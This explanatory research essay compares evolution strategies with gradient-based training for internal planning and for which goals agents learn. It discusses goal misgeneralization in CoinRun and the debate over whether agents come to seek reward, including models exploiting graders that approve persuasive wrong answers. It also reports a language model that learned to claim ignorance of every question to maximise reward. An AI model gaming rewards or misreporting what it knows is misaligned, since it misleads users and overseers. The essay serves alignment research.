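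### How much behaviour each update tests

A second version of the comparison with evolution does seem to favour ES. A mutation affects an animal for its whole life, so natural selection tests it in many circumstances. A gradient update, on this argument, is a collection of changes that each improve performance on a single training example. Evolution should therefore favour general methods such as search, while gradient descent favours narrow fixes.

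One reply is that training uses batches, and the average of the gradients for many examples is the gradient of their average loss. If one example gives a gradient of (5, 1) and another gives (−5, 1), the average is (0, 1), so the change that helps only one example cancels out and the change that helps both remains. A batch can still contain many narrow improvements, but so can a score that ES averages over the same examples.

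Another reply is that reinforcement learning can test much more than one short response, since a language model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it receives a reward. By then each weight has affected every word, so training can strengthen a general way of working through problems. This depends on episode length, and both types of rule can use long episodes. ES usually gives each noisy copy one score for everything it did, and REINFORCE can also credit every action with the final reward.

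The Sokoban agent suggests that learning to plan may not require rewards from the full episode. Guez and colleagues trained it with truncated returns, adding up the rewards for a limited number of steps and using the network's own estimate for the rest, and it still learned to plan. The agent used its recurrent weights three times per move, so even a short stretch of play tested them repeatedly.

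A more specific argument for ES applies when the behaviour of interest spans separate conversations. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a language model a factual question in one conversation and, in another, whether it knew the answer. The reward was 2 if the model answered correctly and said it knew, 0 if it answered wrongly but said it knew, and 1 if it said it didn't know, regardless of its answer. On a measure where 0 means the model's claims about what it knows are unrelated to its accuracy, ES training raised a 3-billion-weight Qwen model's score from 0.29 to 1.02.

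Park and colleagues argue that ES suits this task because it can score a noisy copy's behaviour across several contexts, whereas backpropagation can't compute gradients across separate runs. That is true if the trainer needs a derivative of the combined reward itself. REINFORCE doesn't. If R is the reward for a pair of sampled answers, y₁ and y₂, the gradient of its average is:

E[R × (∇log p(y₁) + ∇log p(y₂))]

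Backpropagation can calculate the two log-probability terms separately, and the trainer multiplies both by the shared reward. So the task doesn't require ES, though ES may still work better in practice.

### Building something from several parts

A third reply to the evolution argument is that gradient descent can change many weights at once, so it might build mechanisms that evolution would have to build one mutation at a time. This contrast is too simple for biology, because a single mutation can have many effects. It also needs care for neural networks, because the gradient measures each weight's effect with the others held fixed.

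Take a network that needs two parts, a and b, each useless without the other. Let its output be a × b, its target be 1, and both weights start at 0. The gradient is zero, because changing either weight alone does nothing. Now give each weight noise of plus or minus 0.1:

| Noise on (a, b) | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.9801 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.01 | 0.9801 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | −0.01 | 1.0201 |
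| (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.01 | 1.0201 |

Two of the noisy copies are better than the original. A genetic algorithm could keep either one and build on it. Evolution strategies (ES) averages their changes, which are in opposite directions, so the average update is zero. Although ES tests several changes together, both improvements are lost here in the averaging.

In practice, neither rule would stay stuck. Random starting weights would normally give backpropagation a nonzero gradient. At a = b = 0.1, for example, the gradient is about −0.2 for each weight, so both rules raise the weights. In a finite population, the ES updates also rarely cancel exactly.

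If a search procedure brings no benefit until several parts work, the loss could be flat over a large region. Evolution strategies (ES) can sometimes cross such a region because a few of the randomly perturbed copies of the network land beyond it. But if 20 weights each have to move by more than one standard deviation in a particular direction, the chance that one copy does this is about one in 10 quadrillion, so even a population of a million would almost never include one that does. The way the rule estimates the gradient could therefore affect whether internal search develops, but probably only when the flat region is small.

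### What random actions might favour

Another possible difference comes from where each rule adds its noise. A policy gradient samples the agent's actions, so the agent sometimes makes a move other than the one it rates highest. Half the levels in the main Sokoban training set take the agent 30 moves or fewer. If it deviated from its highest-rated move 5% of the time, it would complete 30 moves without a slip in 21% of attempts. This creates pressure to replan after a slip.

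ES can train an agent that always takes its top-ranked move. Such an agent gets less practice at recovering from its own mistakes, although the noise in its weights still causes some. Planning could therefore be less useful to it, particularly if training has so few levels that it can learn a fixed sequence of moves for each. With the 900,000 levels in Guez and colleagues' largest training set, memorizing sequences would be nearly impossible under either rule.

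As with greedy decoding in language models, this difference comes from how people usually run the two methods, and a trainer could also sample actions under ES.

### The comparison that is missing

No one seems to have published the results of training the same architecture on the same planning task with both kinds of rule and then looking for search inside the resulting networks. Existing comparisons each leave out something important.

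Several studies have trained language models by ES and by GRPO on puzzles that could involve search, such as Countdown. Abdi and colleagues found that ES came within three to four percentage points of GRPO on Countdown and three mathematics tasks. Qiu and colleagues also applied ES to two other kinds of puzzle that the original models did poorly on. These results measure accuracy, and a model could reach the same accuracy by searching internally, writing out its attempts, or recognizing familiar patterns.

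Ba and colleagues came closer to measuring the decision process. They trained a small model on school mathematics and tracked its entropy on science questions, meaning how evenly it spread its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy dropped substantially under GRPO but changed little under ES. The GRPO model had therefore concentrated its probability on fewer tokens, but we can't tell from this whether either model compared plans. Both started from the same pretrained model, so any search they did might have come from pretraining.

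Other work compares internal structure but doesn't involve planning. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) examined image-generating networks from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. These networks had radically different internal representations from networks trained by gradient descent. This shows that the search process can greatly affect a network's internal representations, but people choosing pictures is very different from ES averaging scores.

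*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) compared gradient descent with a genetic algorithm and found a similar sequential pattern of learning in both. The pattern changed when evolution was used to prepare networks for later gradient descent, a process called evolutionary conditioning. These networks then learned faster, although their loss had stayed high throughout the evolutionary phase. So the effect on learning may depend more on what evolution is used for than on the use of evolution itself. This study didn't test for internal search either.

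Sokoban would be a good place to run the missing experiment, because researchers already know what a plan looks like inside this type of network. They could start several pairs of networks from identical weights and train one of each pair by policy gradients and the other by ES, on the same levels and with the same reward. They would then need to measure:

1. **Whether the network has a plan.** They should train new probes for each network, since the two may store their plans differently, and compare these with probes that see only the board.
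2. **Whether the plan controls behaviour.** Changing it should make the agent take the corresponding route.
3. **Whether the network compares alternatives.** In levels with two good routes, both should appear before one suppresses the other, and blocking the competition should leave both active.
4. **Whether extra time helps.** Waiting should improve the decoded plan as well as the share of levels solved.
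5. **Whether the method generalizes.** Guez and colleagues' agent trained with four boxes and lost only 3.5% of its performance with seven, while a smaller version lost 18.5%.

If ES solved only 80% of levels, the researchers should compare its network with an earlier copy of the policy-gradient network that also solved 80%. A failed probe wouldn't prove that a network had no plan, because a simple classifier can miss information stored in a complicated form. The behavioural tests would help catch such cases.

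Two more groups would help explain any difference. One would use policy gradients with random noise added to the weights, to see whether noise alone changes the mechanism. The other would use ES with randomly sampled actions, to remove the difference in how the agents explore.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Bush and colleagues trained their agent for 250 million moves. If ES used 1,000 noisy copies of the network, each playing one 120-move level per update, that many moves would allow only about 2,000 updates. Smaller boards with fewer boxes would reduce the computation, but they would still have to be hard enough that simple rules of thumb couldn't solve them.

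An alternative that needs less compute would be to take a planner already trained with policy gradients and continue training it on harder levels with each rule. That would show whether ES preserves or improves an existing search procedure, but not whether ES could have produced one from random weights.

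## Whether the rule affects which goal is learned

The agent that ran past the coin is the standard example of goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained it on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. They used PPO, a policy-gradient method, as the training rule.

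In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Even an agent that pays no attention to the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. The real agent hit the coin more often than that, so the coin had some influence. But running right was clearly the stronger tendency, and it appeared again when they repeated the training with different random seeds.

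When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test. Increasing the share of these levels helped further.

Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a substitute goal when it is easier than the intended one, because it either depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. For example, in one of their games, an agent can make progress to the right at every step but reaches a coin only once per level. In another game, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network, the images or the training rule.

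A result from the CoinRun agent suggests that the learning signal can affect which substitute a network learns. The part of the agent that chose actions learned to move right, while the part that predicted future reward learned to associate reward with a particular place in the level. Both parts trained on the same levels by backpropagation, but the first followed a policy gradient and the second learned from errors in its predictions.

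### When the reward can't decide

Suppose running right and fetching the coin earn exactly the same reward in every training level. The reward then contains no information about which goal the trainer intended, so no training rule can extract any. If a path through weight space leads from one goal to the other without changing the score, backpropagation computes a slope of zero along it, and a perturbation rule with small noise estimates the same slope on average. *Goal Misgeneralization* attributes the outcome in such cases to the model's inductive biases and to random effects such as the starting weights.

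This suggests that a trainer who wants a different goal should change the levels before changing the rule. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) did that in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Their example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. Suppose the best possible reward in each maze is 1, training stops once the mouse's average reward is within 0.05 of that, and the cheese is somewhere else in 2% of mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner loses at most 0.02 on average, so training can stop with the wrong goal in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of unusual mazes is no larger than the permitted shortfall.

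Their alternative adds an adversary that chooses the mazes where the mouse has the most regret, which is the gap between what it earns and what the best possible mouse would earn. If the mouse runs to an empty corner, the adversary can choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the regret is close to 1. They prove that a mouse whose worst-case regret is within 0.05 of the lowest achievable also earns within 0.05 of the best possible reward on any new mixture of the same mazes. In their grid-world experiments, ordinary training on random levels led to goal misgeneralization. Training with an adversary was more robust but sometimes still failed, because practical methods don't always find the agent the theorem describes.

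The method works only if the trainer can produce the unusual levels and reward the agent correctly on them. It doesn't require a new update rule, and a trainer could use the same kind of adversary with evolution strategies (ES).

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, a post mainly about whether AI abilities will jump suddenly, Pope also expects data to matter more than the optimizer. Pope predicts that replacing the Adam optimizer with LION would have very little effect on how nice a language model is, but reports no experiment that tests this. Both optimizers use gradients from backpropagation, so switching between them is a much smaller change than switching to ES.

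### Two cues that agree in training

The two-weight unit can serve as a toy version of CoinRun. The input of 3 represents a strong cue to go right, and the input of 1 represents a weaker cue to go to the coin. A positive output moves the agent right and a negative output moves it left. In training, the coin is always on the right and the target is 1. In the test, the coin is on the left, so the coin cue changes sign and the inputs become 3 and −1.

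Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches the weights (0.3, 0.1). In training, the "go right" cue then supplies 0.9 of the output and the coin cue 0.1, simply because the "go right" input is larger. In the test, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the agent goes right and misses the coin.

Weight perturbation reaches the same solution plus a random drift n along the null direction (1, −3)/√10. The drift doesn't affect the training output, but it changes the test output by 6n/√10, to about 0.8 + 1.9n. The agent therefore seeks the coin if n is below about −0.42, which is when the coin cue supplies more than half of the training output.

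With a step size of 0.01 and 30 noisy copies per update, the drift formula gives these results:

| Updates | Standard deviation of the drift | Runs that end with a coin-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 48,000 | 0.4 | 15% |
| 300,000 | 1 | 34% |

All of these runs perform equally well in training. Their average weights match those from gradient descent, so weight perturbation does not systematically favor the coin, but it does make the runs vary more. Node perturbation does not add this variation here, because each of its updates is a multiple of the inputs (3, 1). When the weights start at zero, it always produces an agent that goes right.

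Random starting weights cause the same kind of scatter, because gradient descent and node perturbation don't change the unit's position along the null direction. If the starting positions have a standard deviation of 0.4, 15% of gradient descent runs produce a coin-seeking agent. Adding drift with a standard deviation of 0.2 raises this to only 17%, so drift has to be fairly large to make much difference when the starting weights are already random.

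Drift moves a language model far in total but very little in any one direction. With the settings that Hoy and colleagues used, 100 ES updates move the model about 0.0014 along a typical null direction, slightly less than the noise in a single copy. Researchers could test whether this is enough to change a goal by adding random noise of the same size to many copies of a CoinRun agent and counting how many go for the coin. The consistent results across random seeds suggest that few would go for the coin, since a new seed normally changes the starting weights too.

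Noise in the weights can also shift the goal in the same direction in every run. In the version of the unit with two weights in series for each input, gradient descent ends near a = 0.33, b = 0, and the agent goes right in the test. The smoothed loss that ES follows leads instead to about a = 0, b = 0.99. The test output is then −0.99, so the agent goes to the coin. ES favours the weaker cue here because noise in that path disturbs the output less. If the coin cue were stronger, ES would produce the agent that misses the coin, so this result doesn't mean that ES favours intended goals.

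The rule can matter even when the reward distinguishes between the two goals. Suppose 2% of the training levels have the coin on the left, with a target of −1. Now only a = 0, b = 1 fits every level. Gradient descent on the average loss, with a learning rate of 0.01, cuts the loss from 1 to 0.06 in 20 steps, but the agent still goes right wherever the coin is. It starts going left for a coin on the left only after about 400 steps. The rare levels do correct the goal, but slowly, because the loss has about 140 times less curvature in the direction of that correction than in the most curved direction.

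In a large network, weight perturbation must take much smaller steps than gradient descent, so with the same computation it could leave the wrong goal uncorrected. In the theorem from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, this corresponds to a larger permitted shortfall. To compare the two rules, researchers would need to match networks on their scores on the rare levels as well as their average scores, because those levels affect the average so little.

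### What the reward reinforces

Training rules also differ in whether they assign credit to actions, to random perturbations inside the network, or to changes in its weights. Whether this difference affects a network's goals depends on what reward does to the network.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against the common assumption that an agent trained on reward will by default come to aim at reward itself. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE.

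In Turner's main example, a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the agent does this, its network processes information about trash and cans, so training strengthens tendencies such as grabbing trash when it comes into view. The agent has never pressed the button, so training has never strengthened a tendency to press it. The agent may later learn what the button does, but that knowledge alone doesn't give the agent a reason to press it.

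One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as putting trash away, so selection alone doesn't favour reward optimizers.

An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* fits this view. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the right order. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties, which it could observe because its past reward was one of its inputs. So an agent can receive information about its reward without aiming at reward, although this agent was much simpler than the ones people worry about.

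In a comment on Turner's post, however, Paul Christiano expects gradient descent to favour reward-seeking over time in more sophisticated agents. He argues that an agent that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. The two policies earn the same only if the reward matches task completion perfectly, which Christiano calls an extremely strong condition. For example, if a grader sometimes approves persuasive wrong answers, a reward-seeking model has an advantage on every question it can't solve.

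Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested how reward-seeking might start. A curious agent that receives its reward as an input might notice the number and consider trying to increase it. If it decides not to try, a small change to its weights that reversed the decision would increase its expected reward, so training should push the weights toward that change. Pope replied that a policy gradient can't make this change if the agent never tries the alternative, because the update uses only the actions the agent took.

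The training rule could matter to this disagreement. A policy gradient can strengthen a tendency to seek reward only by learning from actions the agent has taken. ES directly tests noisy copies of the agent, some of which will have a slightly stronger tendency to seek reward. If those copies behave differently and score higher, the update strengthens the tendency. But if the noise is too small to change any copy's behaviour, ES gets no information about the tendency. With small noise and randomly sampled actions, both rules follow the same gradient on average, so a lasting difference would probably require larger noise.

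Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy gradients in general. The revised post describes reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

A policy gradient changes each weight according to how much a small change to it would affect the action's probability, regardless of what the weight contributed at the time. Suppose the two-cue unit has a weight of −0.2 on the coin cue and 0.3 on the other cue, and the agent goes right with a probability that rises with the unit's output. In training, the inputs are 1 and 3, so the coin cue counts against going right, and the agent goes right mainly because of the other cue. If it goes right and earns an above-average reward, the policy gradient raises both weights in proportion to their inputs, even though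 the weight on the coin cue had worked against the rewarded action.

A computation can also cause an action and get almost no credit. Suppose a hidden unit applies the tanh function, which levels off at 1, to a summed input of 5. Its output is 0.9999, and the slope there is only about 0.0002, so the weights leading into the unit barely change even if it alone caused the action.

Node perturbation seems closer to Turner's original description, because it reinforces random perturbations that happened before the reward. REINFORCE with random hidden units comes closer still, because it reinforces each unit's whole output, even if that output didn't affect the result.

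However, both methods follow the gradient when averaged over many trials, if the noise is small. Node perturbation therefore also raises the weight of −0.2 on the coin cue and gives little credit to the weights leading into the saturated unit, because pushing that unit's sum from 5 to 5.1 hardly changes its output and therefore the score. Node perturbation reinforces the random push and gives no special credit to the computation that produced the unit's normal input.

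Averaging may not help if early luck changes what the agent does next. Williams's unit, for example, could settle on the smaller of two rewards after a few unlucky trials. An agent could settle on a substitute goal in the same way, and a noisier rule would make this more likely. This is only a possibility, since none of these experiments compared how often it happens under different rules.

### How far credit reaches

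A goal also depends on which consequences the trainer counts. Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes an old debate about how to assign credit in learning programs made of many simple rules. In "Michigan style" systems, each rule earned credit separately and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. This allowed parasites, which earned credit by activating useful rules without contributing anything. "Pittsburgh style" systems evaluated a whole set of rules together.

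Demski considers backpropagation the correct version of what the Michigan systems attempted. ES is more like the Pittsburgh approach because it scores whole networks. Neither backpropagation nor ES should reward a parasite on average, because if changing a part doesn't affect the score, the part's gradient is zero and perturbing it gives a noisy copy no advantage.

Demski is more concerned about a difference between predicting and acting. When a network is trained to predict the next word, its prediction can soon be compared with the actual word, which shows how the network should change. When an agent is trained on reward, the reward doesn't show what other actions would have led to, or which of the agent's earlier actions was responsible. Demski calls this the "gradient gap". The usual way to close it is to learn to predict future reward, then use the predictions to train the agent's choices.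 Demski conjectured, with little confidence, that any such system is myopic, meaning that training doesn't push it to take account of some of its actions' effects.

REINFORCE is a possible exception because it doesn't have to predict anything, and a commenter named Rohin offered it as a counterexample. Demski replied that REINFORCE credits the rewards in an episode to the actions in that episode, so the agent never learns how its actions affect later episodes, which is itself a form of myopia.

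Rohin then suggested dropping the episodes and, each time a reward arrives, crediting every earlier action, with less credit for older ones. Demski at first saw this as a crude built-in assumption that actions mostly affect rewards that come soon afterwards, but later agreed that the mistakes in assigning credit should average out. An unavoidable punishment discourages whatever the agent did before it, but at other times an undeserved reward encourages the same actions. The fading credit works as a discount on later rewards. Demski concluded that REINFORCE might be a real counterexample, though it may still need an environment in which similar situations recur.

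Discounting can greatly change what an agent learns to pursue. If credit falls by 10% per step, a reward of 10 that arrives 50 steps later counts for only about 0.05, so the agent learns to take a reward of 1 now instead. ES also has a horizon. If each noisy copy plays one episode and is scored by its total reward, all rewards within the episode count equally and later ones are ignored. Trainers can adjust the horizon under either type of rule.

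The trained network's goal can still extend beyond that horizon. If an agent also pursues an outcome that would occur after the episode ends, and this doesn't lower its reward during the episode, neither REINFORCE nor ES would remove the longer-term goal.

Episode length can also change the learned goal by changing which situations the agent encounters. In a grid game from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 if a monster catches it. Each shield it picks up destroys one monster on contact. When episodes lasted 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, and the agent learned to concentrate on shields. In tests that lasted 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not make this mistake.

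A reward can also span separate conversations, as it did when Park and colleagues trained language models to judge what they know. Their own comparison confirms that this task doesn't require ES, because GRPO also raised the models' scores for self-knowledge, on which 0 is chance level:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
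| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 0.29 | 0.87 | 1.02 |

ES did better, and on the smaller model it needed less than a quarter of the computation. But the difference is one of degree.

Park and colleagues also tested the models with a new kind of prompt that told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. This comes closer to a test of goals, because a model could have learned either to judge its own knowledge or just to handle the questions used in training. For the smaller model, the decision to answer or abstain matched its knowledge on 64.6% of questions after ES and 55.1% after GRPO, compared with 52.3% before training. However, the ES model had also learned the training task better than the GRPO model, so it might have learned a more general ability or just made more progress on the same one.

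A reward that combines conversations can also teach a model to do badly in one conversation in order to do better in another. In one experiment, Park and colleagues rewarded the smaller model only when its claim about whether it knew an answer matched its performance. After ES training with the usual settings, the model replied "I don't know" to every factual question, so it could earn the full reward by always claiming not to know. With a smaller step size, it still answered 36% of questions correctly, down from 43% before training. Changing one setting of the same rule therefore greatly affected which strategy the model learned.

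### Evolution's two levels

Arguments about the goals of trained networks often refer to human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more descendants, but people mostly pursue other things, such as food and love. Langosco and colleagues use this example to illustrate how a difficult goal can lead to easier substitutes. Turner uses it to argue that selecting for something doesn't necessarily produce an agent that aims at it. By this analogy, ES might seem especially likely to produce unintended goals, because it resembles evolution more than backpropagation does.

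Pope argues that evolution tells us little about AI training because it worked on two levels. Genes build a brain, and the brain then learns from experience. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the 20 years of a generation, while evolution makes one. When a person dies, everything they learned is lost except what they passed on through culture. The brain learns from its own reward signals and from errors in its predictions, neither of which measures the number of descendants, so it is not surprising that people pursue goals other than having descendants.

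Pope also argues that a modern person and an ancient one are more like two separate training runs on different data than like one trained network meeting unfamiliar inputs, because each person's brain learns afresh in their own environment. A difference between the two people therefore doesn't show how one trained network will behave in a new situation. Christiano also finds the human comparison weak, partly because brains do much more than search for behaviour that earns reward.

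Even if Pope is right, goal misgeneralization doesn't require two levels of optimization. The CoinRun agent was a feedforward network, and it learned the wrong goal even though PPO directly adjusted the weights that produced its behaviour. Pope's argument weakens human evolution as evidence about AI, but it doesn't remove the evidence from AI training itself.

ES doesn't have evolution's two-level structure when it trains a network's own weights. A noisy copy's weights don't change while it plays, so there aren't a billion learning steps between one ES update and the next, and the copy has no separate internal reward to learn from. In this respect, ES is more like learning within a lifetime than evolution.

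Some networks adapt during an episode, through their memory or the text they have read so far. This is a kind of inner learning, but it can occur in networks trained with backpropagation as well as in those trained with evolution strategies (ES).

A trainer could give ES the missing level by using it to adjust something that shapes learning, such as a reward function or a set of starting weights. Each copy would then learn for a long time by another rule before receiving its score. If ES were adjusting the reward function, the copies could learn to pursue something other than what the score measures, as people did under evolution. Backpropagation can also make these outer adjustments. Pope mentions one such method, which used 10 to 40 times as much computation for the inner learning as for the outer, far below evolution's ratio of a billion to one. Later work got about the same performance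 with almost no inner learning.
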